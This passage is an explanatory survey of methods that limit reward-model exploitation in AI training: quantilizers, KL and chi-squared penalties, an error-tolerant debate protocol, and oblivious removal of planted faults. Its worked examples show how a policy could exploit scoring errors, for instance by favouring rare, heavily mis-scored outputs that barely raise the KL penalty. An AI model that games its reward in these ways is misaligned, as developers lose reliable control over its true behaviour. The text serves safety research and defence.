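The base distribution could come from recordings of people doing the task, or from a language model before reinforcement learning. A developer can audit either one before training, and the audit stays useful because the quantilizer limits how much more likely any output can become. If 30,000 checks find no harmful outputs, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful outputs below 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that rate at most 100-fold, so its own rate is below 0.01 with the same confidence.

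But the auditor still has to recognise harm, and the average harm depends on how bad the rarest outputs are. If one output in a million does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary bad one, it adds 0.001 to the average, ten times the figure in the example. An audit of 30,000 outputs would probably not include such an output.

### Penalties for moving away from the starting policy

Developers more often use a KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) is the probability of output a under the new policy and π₀(a) is its probability under the starting policy. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence. The optimal policy's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by e^(score/β) and rescaled to add up to 1.

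In the emoji example, refusals start with a probability of 70 per cent and score 1, while emoji answers start at 0.01 per cent and are mistakenly scored 1.1. The table shows how often each method gives an emoji answer with that score and with a mistaken score of 11.

| Method | Emoji answers score 1.1 | Emoji answers score 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | 100% | 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
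| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.04% | Nearly 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 76% | Nearly 100% |

The right β depends on the size of the error, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β to 10 would keep the emoji answers rare even if they scored 11. But the policy would then hardly learn from the correct scores either, and the share of its answers that are dangerous instructions in plain English would fall only from 30 per cent to about 28 per cent.

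Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some kinds of error no β is large enough. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose that chance is 1/t³, and a policy raises it to 10/t but otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about 10 to the average score. When t is 10,000, the policy makes such outputs a billion times as common, from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Yet the KL divergence is only about

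0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02.

When t is a million, the same gain in score incurs a penalty of only about 0.0003. A policy can gain any amount of score with almost no penalty by choosing rarer and larger errors, while its true reward stays close to the starting policy's. If the chance of a large error fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the same gain would incur a penalty of about 10 in both cases.

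These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. For one of the models, they also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. A policy that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search every text, and later reward models may differ.

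Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of the true reward. Other researchers have found that training against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because the error and the true reward are not independent.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, as pass-or-fail labels do. This can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both were beyond the limit. Limiting the reward also doesn't prevent exploitation. Training could increase a trick's frequency from one in a million outputs to half of all outputs, at a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats from the original policy.

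### A distance that penalises rare outputs more

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends using the chi-squared divergence instead. It averages the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), minus 1, rather than the ratio's logarithm. For the trick that grows from one in a million outputs to half of them, the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000.

Their guarantee assumes that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r on the starting policy's behaviour. If both are measured in their own standard deviations on that behaviour, then

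gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the divergence. In the emoji example, r is about 0.9997. A policy that always gives emoji answers gains 0.87 standard deviations in score but has a χ² of 9,999, so the square root is 2.40 and the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 1.53. A policy that always refuses gains 0.65 with a square root of only 0.016, so its true reward must rise by at least 0.64. Maximising the right-hand side therefore favours refusal.

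Laidlaw and colleagues also measure distance by the situations a policy reaches, instead of comparing only its choices in each situation. In one of their examples, a system controls insulin for simulated patients, and its score counts the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the starting policy, but over many steps it pushes patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

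The table shows the true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better. The first two rows are in thousands. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model served as the true reward.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on situations and choices | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
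| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The new penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was large for blood glucose and small for the chatbot. Both comparisons use the best strength for each kind of penalty, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. However, the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths.

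To use the formula, a developer needs to estimate r by comparing scores with better judgements of the starting policy's behaviour. A sample of 10,000 answers could easily contain no emoji answers. The estimated correlation would then be 1, the formula would give a penalty of zero, and training could lead the policy directly to emoji answers.

### Letting a debater overturn some human answers

Other researchers try to make the labelling process itself tolerate errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes a version of debate that assumes people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of the small questions they are given. It does not assume that anyone knows which answers are wrong.

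One AI, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only when her argument would survive errors on any share ε of the questions.

Suppose Alice argues that a company ordered the goods on an invoice, and Bob can mark at most a fraction ε of all questions, here 0.03 per cent. Questions about delivery records make up 0.02 per cent. If her argument relies only on those records, Bob marks them and wins, even if the records are accurate. If questions about the supplier's emails make up another 0.02 per cent, and either source is enough to prove the order, Bob cannot mark both and Alice wins. The protocol therefore rejects some true statements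 in order to protect against wrong answers.

Bob's rule has to cover too many possible questions for him to write it out. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. For each question, the judge asks a fresh copy of Cliff whether to reject the human answer. Before the debate starts, the judge checks on a random sample of questions that Cliff doesn't reject too many human answers. However, Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers to reject anywhere in the argument, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually during the debate but doesn't know how, because different branches of the argument can use the same questions.

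The limit on Bob also depends on the distribution of questions it refers to, since trained debaters may ask questions very different from the ones people normally receive.

In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai objected that no experiment can verify ε, because many of the questions have no known answer to check people's answers against. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about ε if the developer also knew the distribution of questions. Otherwise, Irving suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

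The first option misses any mistake that the expert team shares with ordinary labellers. The second measures how much error the system can guard against while still doing useful work, not how much error there is. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of questions but useful work stops when ε exceeds 0.1 per cent, the developer will choose a value too low to give any guarantee.

Dai also doubted that many important questions have arguments robust enough for Alice to win. Dai's analogy was a debate about whether a particular program ever halts, in which the judge can consult an oracle that answers this for any program. Only a tiny share of all programs are relevant to the one in dispute, so Bob can overturn every useful answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove the result without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this analogy. If important questions in practice also depend on a few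 specialised judgements, the protocol will often reject true answers.

Even a perfect debate can only reproduce the result of the longer process it stands in for, in which people would answer every small question. Irving notes that systematic human bias can make that result unsafe even before debate training begins, and hopes that protocols like this one can handle part of the problem.

### Removing faults without finding them

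Some deliberately planted faults escape every efficient test, but a developer may still be able to remove them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing faults without detecting them to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose it keeps only the last three digits of each result, and a user wants 332 + 418. The user picks a random number, say 517, and has the program calculate 332 + 517 = 849 and 418 − 517, which is −99, or 901 in this arithmetic. The program then adds 849 and 901 to get 750, the correct answer. The chance that all three steps are right is about 61 per cent. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be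 right about 99 per cent of the time, even if the program always gets 332 + 418 itself wrong.

The same idea can work for a model that assigns scores. Suppose the true score is close to a weighted sum of n features, so that it changes steadily along any straight line. To score an output, the developer picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. The developer then extrapolates from the model's scores at those points to estimate the output's score. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of a few corrupted scores. An attacker gains little by corrupting the model near a chosen output, because the method rarely uses the model's scores there.

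This method needs no new labelled examples, but it magnifies ordinary inaccuracy. With 100 features, the basic version guarantees a score within 1 point only if the model is within 0.0005 points on nearly all ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version that loses less accuracy when the true scores contain only harmless noise, and another for true scores that follow a polynomial.

Developers can also rebuild a whole model when a few simple patterns in yes-or-no features largely determine the true label, as in a short decision tree. An algorithm finds these patterns by querying the suspect model, and the developer re-estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples. The attacker's choices then have almost no effect on the new model.

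These guarantees require no trust in the model's supplier, but the model must be accurate on average, which the developer can test on a random sample with good labels. The developer must also know what ordinary inputs look like and that the true labels have the required mathematical form. In a different setting, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) found that defence is possible for some families of functions but not for others.

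The guarantees hold even when an adversary chooses the input, which is useful when a policy is searching for errors in a reward model. But nobody knows how to write the quality of an essay as a weighted sum or a short decision tree. The methods also remove only errors that depart from the overall pattern of the labels. If raters consistently give flattering answers two extra points, that bonus is part of the pattern, and the cleaned model will still add it.
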